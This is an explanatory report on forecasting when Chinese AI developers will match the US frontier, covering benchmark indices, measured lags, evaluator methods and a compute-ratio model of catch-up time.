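# Assumptions in forecasts of which actors reach frontier AI capability and when

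## What these forecasts claim and what they assume

Forecasts of who will reach frontier AI capability estimate when a particular country, company or group will have an AI system as capable as some reference system, usually the best of its day. The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached by a given date. The research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, so public debate centres on how soon Chinese developers will catch up.

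Estimates of when China will catch up with the US in AI differ widely. In January 2026 Justin Lin, head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would surpass OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20 percent. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at Tencent, thought China could realistically catch up in the same three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the American lead as already "gone". Some of this spread reflects real disagreement about the industry, but a good deal of it comes from people giving dates for different events.

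### Actor, level and date

Each of these forecasts includes an actor, a capability level and a date. If any of the three is vague, later events cannot prove the forecast wrong.

An exchange from June 2026 is typical of these forecasts. Elon Musk wrote on X that a Chinese rival to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, would arrive "Probably Q1", meaning early 2027. Tang Jie, founder of the Beijing developer Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk that China will have* (2026). Both men run AI businesses, and Tang had an obvious interest in being believed. On 16 July another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3. On a human-preference ranking of front-end (web page) coding, Kimi K3 scored 1,679 and Fable 5 scored 1,631. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics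 problems, Kimi K3 scored about 39 percent, while some American models scored close to 90, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, by the tally of scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Neither Musk nor Tang had named a test, so these results can be used to support either forecast.

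Professional observers disagree about Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

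The level can also be fixed, such as "as good as Fable 5", or moving, such as "as good as the best American model". The moving level rises quickly. By Epoch AI's measure, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but ninth by mid-September because newer models had come out, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction in Tang, who had warned in January that the gap with the United States might be widening, because a developer can be close to a given model and still be losing ground to the company that made it.

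The actor in a forecast can be a laboratory, a country, a coalition, or anyone who can download a model. The last category matters because many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can copy and run. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights on 27 July, so a Chinese company had the capability at least eleven days before the rest of the world could have it. If a developer keeps a model's weights private, the rest of the world may never get that model's capability.

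Forecasters also have to define when a model joins the frontier. Anthropic previewed Mythos 5 to selected organisations in early April 2026 and released Fable 5, a restricted version of it, to the public on 10 June. A forecaster who counts unreleased models starts measuring two months earlier than one who does not.

In the neighbouring field of forecasts about artificial general intelligence, the predicted date depends heavily on the target. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The study also reports that people with similar training and the same data still disagree substantially after the definitions are settled. The remaining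 disagreement is about causes, starting with what a developer needs to build a frontier model.

### What goes into a frontier model

Compute is the computing power, in chips and running time, that developers use to research, train and run AI models. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and urges the US government not to help them catch up, calls compute the most important ingredient. Compute also requires electricity, but electricity is a poor substitute for chips. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI development at the research institute GovAI, argues that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but its laboratories lack advanced chips and memory.

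Methods determine how much a developer gets out of that compute. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, owing to better methods and data. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so a laboratory whose methods become twice as efficient doubles its effective compute without buying a chip. Efficient methods complement compute, because richer rivals adopt the same methods and run them on more chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* made this point in the weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025, when some commentators concluded that large stocks of chips no longer mattered much.

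Some training data is widely available. According to Qian, American and Chinese laboratories begin training on much the same web text, only about 1.1 percent of which is in Chinese. The specialised data for the later stages of training is harder to get, and those stages are growing. Qian cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that their share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent by late 2026. The remaining inputs are people, who devise the methods and run the experiments, and money, which buys most of the other inputs except where a government forbids the sale.

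### Five groups of assumptions

A forecaster has to project these inputs for the follower, the actor whose arrival is in question, and decide how much will reach it from the leader, the actor at the frontier. Diffusion is the spread of a capability, by any route, from whoever had it first to others. R1 is an example, since it came only four months after OpenAI unveiled o1, its first model to reason step by step. The assumptions fall into five groups.

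*Indigenous development* is what the follower can do with its own chips, researchers and methods. The faster its domestic chip output and methods improve, the earlier the forecast date for reaching frontier capability. But Rhodium Group pointed out in early 2025 that foreign toolmakers were still servicing the machines in Chinese chip plants, so part of China's domestic capacity depended on outside help that governments could withdraw.

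*Foreign assistance* covers imported, rented and smuggled chips, published research, other developers' open weights, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Each brings the date forward while it lasts, and obstacles to it push the date back. The main obstacles are export controls, which are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or related services to listed countries or firms. In autumn 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that tighter rules on rented computing, together with defences against distillation, could widen the gap of three to six months to nine months. The article gives no calculation for the nine-month figure, which is best taken as an informed guess.

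*Talent flows* are movements of researchers between actors. Researchers who leave the leader for the follower bring unpublished know-how, so the follower reaches frontier capability sooner. Emigration from the follower delays it. Yao Shunyu, who worked at OpenAI before Tencent, is an example of the first kind of move, but one well-known case doesn't show how many researchers move.

*Closed-laboratory secrecy* slows imitation when the leader hides its methods, which moves the forecast date later. However, a follower with a strong unreleased model may reach the target capability earlier than public evidence suggests. Secrecy also hides the leader's true position, which matters if the forecast counts unreleased models.

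*Stable geopolitics* is the assumption that laws, alliances and supply routes will stay roughly as they are. Tighter controls or a conflict that cut off chips would delay a follower that depends on imports, and looser controls would speed it up. The assumption can fail within days. Three days after Fable 5 was released to the public, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. This made any forecast that relied on Chinese laboratories querying Fable 5 that month out of date.

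Pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier development by one country or by agreement, is also a geopolitical factor. Its effect depends on whether the forecast is about reaching the moving frontier or a fixed level of capability. If only the leader slows down, the follower reaches the moving frontier sooner, but it does not reach a fixed level any sooner and might take longer because it has fewer new models to learn from.

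A forecaster unsure about one of these points can write a conditional forecast, which applies only if a stated event occurs or a stated policy is adopted. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts for informing decisions, because an official can learn little from an unconditional probability about whether a given policy would change it.

### When will a Chinese model match GPT-6 Astra?

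OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and it scores 167 on the ECI. A testable question is when any developer based in China will publicly release a model that scores 167 or more. Unreleased models do not count on either side. ECI scores carry error margins of several points, so the question is settled using the central estimate.

Defining the level by one named model keeps it fixed. "OpenAI's best" would already mean something else, because OpenAI has since replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. The choice of index also matters. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 in September, so a Chinese model that matched one there would have matched both. A single score also leaves out some skills. OpenAI advertises Astra's skill at operating a computer, with a score of 72.6 percent on the OSWorld 2.0 test against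 65.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A Chinese model could reach 167 on the ECI and still be worse at this.

Two quantities are easy to confuse at this point. The lag is how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. The catch-up time is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. They are equal only if the lag stays constant. Suppose for the moment that it does. Epoch AI puts the Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Count forward from 3 September 2026:

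| Lag, if it stays constant | A Chinese model matches Astra in |
|---|---|
| 4 months | January 2027 |
| 7 months | April 2027 |
| 14 months | November 2027 |

The calculation is simple, but its results span ten months, from January to November. Choosing January means assuming that Chinese developers will match their best past performance, while choosing November means expecting them to return to their worst. Either choice has to be justified with evidence about chips, distillation, researchers, secrecy and politics.

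The constant lag is an assumption. At 14 ECI points a year, a seven-month lag equals about eight points. A follower that gained only ten points a year would need nearly ten months to cover them, which would move its projected date from April to late June. The lag could also shrink. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that Chinese laboratories seeking to extract Astra's capabilities have become a growing group of its customers. If the extraction works, it will help them catch up sooner.

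### Who relies on the date

Export-control officials use such forecasts to judge whether controls delay rivals, and by how long. Axios reported that before Kimi K3, American policymakers had been reassured by estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. If the gap is actually smaller, new controls may arrive after the capability they were meant to delay, while a larger gap would mean the government gives up sales and strains alliances for a lead it already had.

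Laboratories face a similar problem when they decide whether to release a powerful model or show it first to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Holding a model back makes sense roughly until someone else offers the same capability. A laboratory that expects rivals later than they arrive will still be holding its model back after a rival's release, when doing so loses customers and protects no one. If it expects them too early, it will release the model sooner than it needed to, and others will have months less to prepare.

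Those others are mainly defenders: software makers, banks, hospitals and the agencies that advise them. They need to repair weaknesses before attackers can download a model that finds them. A forecast that puts that date too late leaves them exposed, and one that puts it too early costs them money and, after a false alarm or two, makes them less attentive. They sometimes have little evidence to work from. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) based its preliminary estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it gave the estimate a wider margin of error than those for the other models.

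The dispute between advocates and opponents of pacing is almost entirely about the length of the lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If they slow down more, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead. By that reasoning, advocates who overestimate the lead would lose it, while opponents who underestimate it would give up time that could have gone into safety work. Anthropic has a commercial stake in keeping the lead large. Qian, who is sceptical of this way of thinking, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

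## Measuring how far behind an actor is

A catch-up forecast starts from the follower's current lag, usually stated in months. Published lags for leading Chinese models in 2026 range from less than two months to eight. Estimates for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cover most of that range, depending on who tested it and how.

### Lag and catch-up time

The lag equals the catch-up time only while the lag stays constant, which it rarely does. Developers publish a new model every few weeks or months, so measured capability rises in steps, and both the lag and the catch-up time jump. Under the Epoch AI rule used below, the lag on a given day is the time since an American model first scored more than one ECI point above that day's best Chinese model. The catch-up time is the gap in ECI points divided by 14 points a year, the frontier's current pace. Both use Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026,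 plus a score of 167 for GPT-6 Astra.

| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese model | Best US score | Lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.6 | 161.7 | 5.2 months | 7.0 months |
| 15 July | Qwen3.7-Max, 153.6 | 162.5 | 7.1 months | 7.7 months |
| 16 July | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 162.5 | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 3 September | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 167 | 6.0 months | 8.3 months |

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 cut the Chinese lag overnight from 7.1 months to 4.4. The lag then grew by a day every day because the best Chinese score did not improve. OpenAI's release of Astra on 3 September did not change the lag that day, but it raised the catch-up time from 4.4 months to 8.3. Evaluators tend to publish soon after a follower's release, when the lag is near its lowest. A forecaster who treats such a figure as typical will forecast too early a date.

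One way to handle the steps is to report a range. The blogger scaling01 placed Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put its lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. Another way is to fit a line through each country's record-setting models and compare the lines, which gave a lag of 6.1 months. Fitted lines remove the steps, but they also obscure a real change of pace until several more models show the same change.

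Catch-up times also need a stated starting date. By the same fitted lines, Chinese models reach the estimated level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027. scaling01 reports this as a gap of 11 months, counting from Mythos Preview's launch in April 2026. The catch-up time is less than eight months if counted from Kimi K3's announcement in July.

### From index points to months

The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, the capability at which a model would score 50 percent, and a slope s, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model of capability C then has an expected score of

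σ(s × (C − D)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, so models that took different tests can share a scale. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, sits at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

Converting points into months depends on which period's pace the forecaster uses. The current pace of 14 points a year began with OpenAI's first reasoning models. Epoch AI measured only six points a year for the non-reasoning models that set records between March 2023 and February 2025. At that pace, an eight-point gap would equal 16 months instead of seven. The date of the change is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

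The scores are also uncertain. Kimi K3's 90 percent interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which at 14 points a year makes its position uncertain by about two months in either direction. That range doesn't include uncertainty about whether the benchmarks measure the right things.

### What the evaluators measured

Epoch AI calculated that China lagged the United States by an average of seven months, applying the one-point rule day by day to data up to December 2025. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

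Epoch AI also compares open-weight models from any country with closed ones, whose weights their developers keep private. In October 2025 it found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of three months since January 2023. For the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so in 2026 this is close to a comparison between China and the United States. This was less true earlier, when Meta, an American company, published some of the best open models. In July 2024 its Llama 3.1-405B scored 129 on the ECI, while the best Chinese model scored about 125. This may partly explain why the open-weight lag was so much shorter than the Chinese lag over nearly the same years.

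In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them with non-public questions (CAISI, 2026). The benchmarks covered cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI had committed to them in advance, so it could not pick them by their results. Its statistical model is simpler than Epoch AI's because it gives each question a difficulty but no slope, and it weights every subject equally. On CAISI's rating scale, 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. CAISI concluded that the Chinese model performed about as well as GPT-5 and was about eight months behind the frontier.

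A later Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, from June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so the lag was about six months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, measures cyber capability alone. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, and had the models attack simulated computer networks without human help. The best open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months in UK AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025. UK AISI cautions that the narrower gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in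 April 2026.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, appears in several of these data sets, so its results show how much the yardstick matters.

| Yardstick | Model matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| ECI, one-point rule | GPT-5 | 6.5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
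| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5 | about 8 months |

The ECI and CAISI both rate the model level with GPT-5, but their estimates of its lag differ by a month and a half. CAISI measures the lag from GPT-5's release in August 2025. Epoch AI measures it from when the leader moved clearly ahead of that level, which happened in October with GPT-5 Pro. Both conventions are defensible, but a forecaster who mixes them will mistake a change of rule for a trend.

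### How eight points became four months

Two figures in Epoch AI's open-weight comparison for 2026 appear to conflict. The average gap was eight ECI points, with a 90 percent interval of seven to 11. At 14 to 15 points a year, eight points correspond to between six and seven months, but the reported average lag is four months.

To decide whether an open model has caught up with a closed one, Epoch AI resamples its benchmark results many times and refits the whole index to each sample. If the open model outscores the closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up. Epoch then measures the lag back to the most recent date when the best closed model was one that the open model has plausibly caught up with.

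Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, illustrates the effect. It scored 151.6 in that edition of the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so by central estimates Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the intervals around the two scores overlap heavily. If Kimi K2.6 scores higher in 5 percent of the samples, Gemini 3 Pro no longer counts as ahead, and the lag is measured from a later, stronger model. GPT-5.2 Pro set the next record on 11 December 2025, which would shorten the lag to 4.3 months or less.

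When Epoch AI required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The small remaining difference is unsurprising because the lag is the number of days between actual releases, while the conversion assumes smooth progress.

The four-month figure is therefore a generous estimate of how close followers are. It suits a defender who wants to know how soon a dangerous capability could plausibly spread. The six-month figure is a better starting point for forecasting a catch-up date, which requires a central estimate. Comparing the four-month figure with the seven-month average for China does not show that the gap has nearly halved, because Epoch AI produced the two numbers with different rules and for different periods.

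### What a 2.7 percent gap means

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the best American and the best Chinese model at 2.7 percent. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) repeated the conclusion that the gap had largely closed. The percentage comes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, and the two models were 39 points apart.

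On such a scale, the share of votes that the higher-rated model should win is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

The 39-point gap in Arena ratings implies that voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons, a modest advantage. This win rate is easier to interpret than the 2.7 percent gap, which is 39 divided by a rating of around 1,450. The rating scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the predicted win rates would stay the same, but the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6 percent.

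Neither number measures time. To convert them into months, a forecaster would need to know how fast the best Arena rating rises. Even then, the result would reflect only what voters notice, and two models can give equally pleasing answers to everyday requests while differing widely on hard problems. Kimi K3 led Claude Fable 5 by 48 points on Arena's ranking for web page coding, which predicts a win rate of 57 percent, but trailed it by five points on the ECI.

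Kimi K3 also beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena's broader text ranking, Axios reported. The two are almost level on the ECI, at 157.3 and 157.7. Opus 4.8 was only seven weeks old at the time, but this does not put the Chinese lag at seven weeks. A match with a recent model implies a short lag only if that model was the best available when it was released. Opus 4.8 was not, because GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.7 on the ECI a month before Opus 4.8 came out.

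### How measured lags mislead

**Tuning to benchmarks.** Developers can train their models towards the public tests that the industry watches. The sign of this is a follower that scores close to the leader on public tests but falls further behind on private ones. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, they scored 44 and 60. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern, scoring 75 percent on the public test and 42 on the private one. Its developer, Z.ai, which sells access to the model, had ranked it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

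PortBench also tests a different skill, moving whole programs from one language to another, so the drop doesn't prove that anyone tuned a model to SWE-Bench. Still, Epoch AI reports that open-weight models generally do worse on private benchmarks, and for that reason it thinks its own estimate of the gap is probably too low. The ECI relies mostly on public results, so its lags for Chinese models may also be too short.

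Developers can get a similar effect by choosing what to report. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for Kimi K3, scaling01 counted 24 that tested vision or agentic work (carrying out tasks with tools). None tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Old tests also make followers look closer to the leader, because the leader has no room to score higher. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 would look equal on three sets of high-school competition mathematics, where the first scored 96 or 97 percent and the second between 96 and 100.

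An actor's lag in one skill can differ by months from its lag in another, so a narrow test can misstate its overall lag. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall but only four in cybersecurity, where it matched Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The measured lag also depends on the type of cybersecurity test. UK AISI also put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks, but in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. UK AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

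UK AISI and CAISI ran Kimi K3 on the same simulated network for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes also asked it to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never gained the ability to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 was well behind on average, but a hospital with weak defences still has reason to care about the one complete network attack.

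Composite indices can be narrow as well. Agentic work and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, on which scaling01 put Kimi K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months, roughly a third of the ECI figure. In all these cases, the warning sign is that the same model's lag changes by months when the test changes.

Epoch AI compares the best model from each country, so its estimate of China's lag is the lag of whichever Chinese company is ahead at the time. Between January and July 2026, the lead passed between Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. Other Chinese companies were much further behind. MiniMax's M3, released in June, was nearly ten months behind the frontier by the one-point rule. In Epoch AI's table of 1 September, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than any model from three American companies, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, although its lead over Google's best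 model was well within the margin of error.

Comparing countries by their typical laboratories would give a different result from comparing them by their best ones. A country's lag can fall sharply after one company's release even though its other companies have not improved, so it is a mistake to apply that lag to all of them. A forecast about "China" can use the best Chinese model, but a forecast about Alibaba has to start from Alibaba's own score, and one about a typical Chinese developer has to start lower still.

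Epoch AI refits the ECI as new results arrive, so old models get new scores. In October 2025, it described an open-weight gap of around seven points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the September 2026 data, those two models are three points apart. The seven-point gap of 2025 and the eight-point gap of 2026 are therefore on different scales and can't be compared directly.

Revisions to model scores can change the lag for a past date. In the edition with data to December 2025, no Chinese model had come within a point of o3, which dated from April, so the lag on 1 December was 7.5 months. By September 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2's score had risen from 144.6 to 146.5, close enough to o3 to count as a match, which reduces the lag for 1 December to 5.7 months. The lag would fall to 3.8 months if another OpenAI model, o3-pro, had scored 0.05 points lower, because it exceeds the one-point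 limit by only 0.04. Looking up the same model in both editions shows whether its score has changed. If it has, both scores in a comparison should come from the newer edition.

### A starting lag for the Astra forecast

On the ECI, Chinese models lagged by 6.0 months on the day Astra was released. Between mid-May and early September, that lag ranged from 4.4 to 7.1 months as models came out. CAISI's broader tests, which include some private questions, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Six months is a fair central estimate of how long a Chinese model will take to match Astra, with four and eight as reasonable limits. The 14-month lag of May 2024 deserves little weight now because it reflects the time Chinese developers took to first match GPT-4.

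The gap in points can be larger than the lag in months suggests. The frontier advances seven points in six months, but Astra scored 9.7 points above Kimi K3, partly because Astra was above trend. Epoch AI's fitted line stood at 165.3 on 3 September, and Astra scored 167. A forecaster who adds six months to Astra's release date assumes that Chinese developers will gain those 9.7 points in six months, a pace of more than 19 points a year. It is safer to start from the 9.7 points, allow an error of at least two and a half points either way for Kimi K3's score, and estimate separately how fast a Chinese developer can gain them.

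## Estimating what an actor can build with its own resources

Chinese developers came within about six months of the frontier using every resource available to them, including rented foreign chips and the outputs of American models. To predict what would happen if some of this outside support grew or disappeared, a forecaster first needs to estimate how far behind they would be without it. Most such estimates start with compute.

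### From a compute ratio to months

A follower's lag in compute is the time since the leader had as much compute as the follower has now. It depends on the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's and on how quickly the leader's compute grew over that time.

A simple model makes this exact. It assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, so two developers with equal effective compute build equally capable models. It uses five quantities:

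- R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's.
- k is the yearly logarithmic growth rate of the leader's compute. A fivefold yearly increase gives k = ln 5 ≈ 1.61.
- a is the same rate for algorithmic progress.
- m is the factor by which outside help, such as distillation, multiplies the follower's effective compute.
- d is the delay, in years, before the leader's methods reach the follower.

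If the leader's effective compute today is E, the follower's is E × m / (R × e^(a·d)). The division by R reflects its smaller stock of chips, and the division by e^(a·d) reflects methods that are d years old. L years ago, the leader's effective compute was E × e^(−(k + a)L). The lag is the value of L that makes the two equal. Taking logarithms of both sides gives, in years,

lag = [ln(R/m) + a·d] / (k + a).

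An actor relying on its own resources gets no help from other developers' models, so m is 1. Setting d to 0 assumes its methods are as good as the leader's, whether it invented them or read about them. The formula then simplifies to ln R / (k + a).

If compute grows fivefold a year and better methods triple what each chip achieves each year, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, doubling every 3.1 months. If the ratio R is 16, the follower is four doublings behind, or 12.3 months.

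Each doubling of R adds 3.1 months to the lag, whether R goes from 2 to 4 or from 50 to 100, so even large errors in R change the lag fairly modestly. A forecaster who uses 8 or 32 instead of 16 gets a lag of 9.2 or 15.4 months. Slower progress lengthens the lag. If compute and efficiency each only tripled every year, an R of 16 would give a lag of 15.1 months, because the leader would have needed longer to grow 16-fold.

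In the formula, k is the leader's growth rate, but the catch-up time depends on the follower's. If the follower's compute grew only fourfold a year, it would need 13.4 months to reach the leader's present level, and its lag would grow by about a month every year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a weak guess that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese companies has not changed much, so a constant R is a reasonable starting assumption. The essay also gives reasons to expect the gap to widen soon, chiefly the scale of American data-centre construction.

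### How fast methods improve

The least certain number in the calculation is a. Different values of a change the result considerably, even if R stays at 16 and compute grows fivefold a year.

| Yearly gain from better methods | Effective compute doubles every | Lag at R = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.1 months | 12.3 months |
| 6-fold | 2.4 months | 9.8 months |
| 10-fold | 2.1 months | 8.5 months |

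The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that campaigns for tighter export controls, has published the best-known estimate based on the same ratio. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, IFP calculates that the top American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. IFP infers a lead of about 13 months from how capabilities have risen with compute. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports that IFP took this relationship from the ECI, but describes the 16 as a ratio of training compute, which is a different quantity because laboratories also use compute for experiments and for serving customers.

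Four doublings in thirteen months means that effective compute doubles every 3.25 months, or grows about 13-fold a year. If compute itself grows fivefold a year, better methods contribute only a 2.6-fold gain. A 2026 report on automated AI research, also from the Institute for Progress, puts the growth of training efficiency at possibly "at least 10x per year". Combined with the same fivefold growth in compute, that rate gives 8.5 months for a ratio of 16. The two figures may measure different kinds of efficiency, but the choice between them changes the estimate by four and a half months.

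Other writers assume that a given compute ratio translates into a longer lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats a tenfold compute advantage as a lead of one to two years. The model gives 10.2 months for the same advantage when effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A lead of one to two years would require growth of only three- to tenfold a year.

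Two features of algorithmic progress help explain the spread. First, progress comes in jumps, so an average depends on which years it covers. Epoch AI notes that the move to reasoning models raised efficiency much more than most other innovations did. Second, some methods, such as the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), save more compute at larger scales. A small laboratory gains less from such a method than a large one does, so using a single value of a for both is a simplification.

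This uncertainty affects how much of China's position can be attributed to outside help. If methods improve threefold a year, the model's unaided lag is 5.3 months longer than the seven-month average Epoch AI measured, but it is only 1.5 months longer if they improve tenfold. The difference may not all be due to American help, because an error in a or R would also produce one.

### Whose chips count

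The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 percent and all other countries 10 percent. It expected those shares to stay about the same through 2027. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 with nearly the same split, 74 percent for the United States and 14 percent for China.

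Dividing 75 by 15 gives an R of 5 and a lag of 7.1 months, almost exactly what Epoch AI measured. This match does not validate the calculation, because no laboratory has all of its country's chips. According to the AI Futures Project, Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute and did not use all of it for AI, OpenAI had between 5 and 10 percent, and DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. Comparing Google with DeepSeek gives an R of 15 and a lag of 12 months. Treating all of a country's chips as one laboratory's would therefore understate DeepSeek's lag by about five months.

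The national total would matter more if a government gathered its chips in one place. The AI Futures Project's scenario assumed that China would begin concentrating compute in 2026 and would have 10 of its 15 percent in a single national project by 2027, while the leading American company held 15 to 20 percent. R would then be between 1.5 and 2, which gives a lag of 1.8 to 3.1 months at the model's slower rate of algorithmic progress. In the scenario itself, China is three to six months behind through 2028.

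The group, which wants the United States to enforce its chip sanctions more strictly, regarded rapid concentration of Chinese compute as an assumption that favoured China. Events in 2026 suggest that it was right, because the lead among Chinese developers kept changing hands, as one would expect from companies with separate stocks of chips. A forecaster can still make a forecast conditional on these companies merging their compute. If a merger cut R from 16 to 4, the unaided lag would fall by half, to about six months.

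A country can also concentrate chips on one training run without merging its laboratories. The compute researcher Lennart Heim argues in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that export controls can hurt a whole ecosystem more easily than any individual run. A company short of chips can still give most of them to one model for a few months. That leaves fewer for customers and for experiments, which account for most of laboratories' compute spending. A single impressive Chinese release is therefore weak evidence that R has fallen.

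Nobody outside the companies knows R precisely. Heim told TIME that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have". IFP's own report on automated research gives a 10-fold American advantage in access to compute, not 16-fold. The 10-fold figure compares the two countries. ChinaTalk describes the 16-fold figure as a comparison of their top laboratories, which makes it the better match for a forecast about a laboratory.

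### What China can make for itself

Even a ratio of 16 includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. A strict estimate of China's own resources has to start with the chips its factories make, mainly Huawei designs manufactured by SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, reports IFP's estimates for 2026 in units of Nvidia's B300 chip, with a weaker chip counted as a fraction of a unit. The American total is about 6.89 million units, and Huawei's is between 62,000 and 160,000. R is therefore between 43 and 111, which gives an unaided lag of 16.7 to 20.9 months if methods improve threefold a year, or 13.3 to 16.6 months if they improve sixfold.

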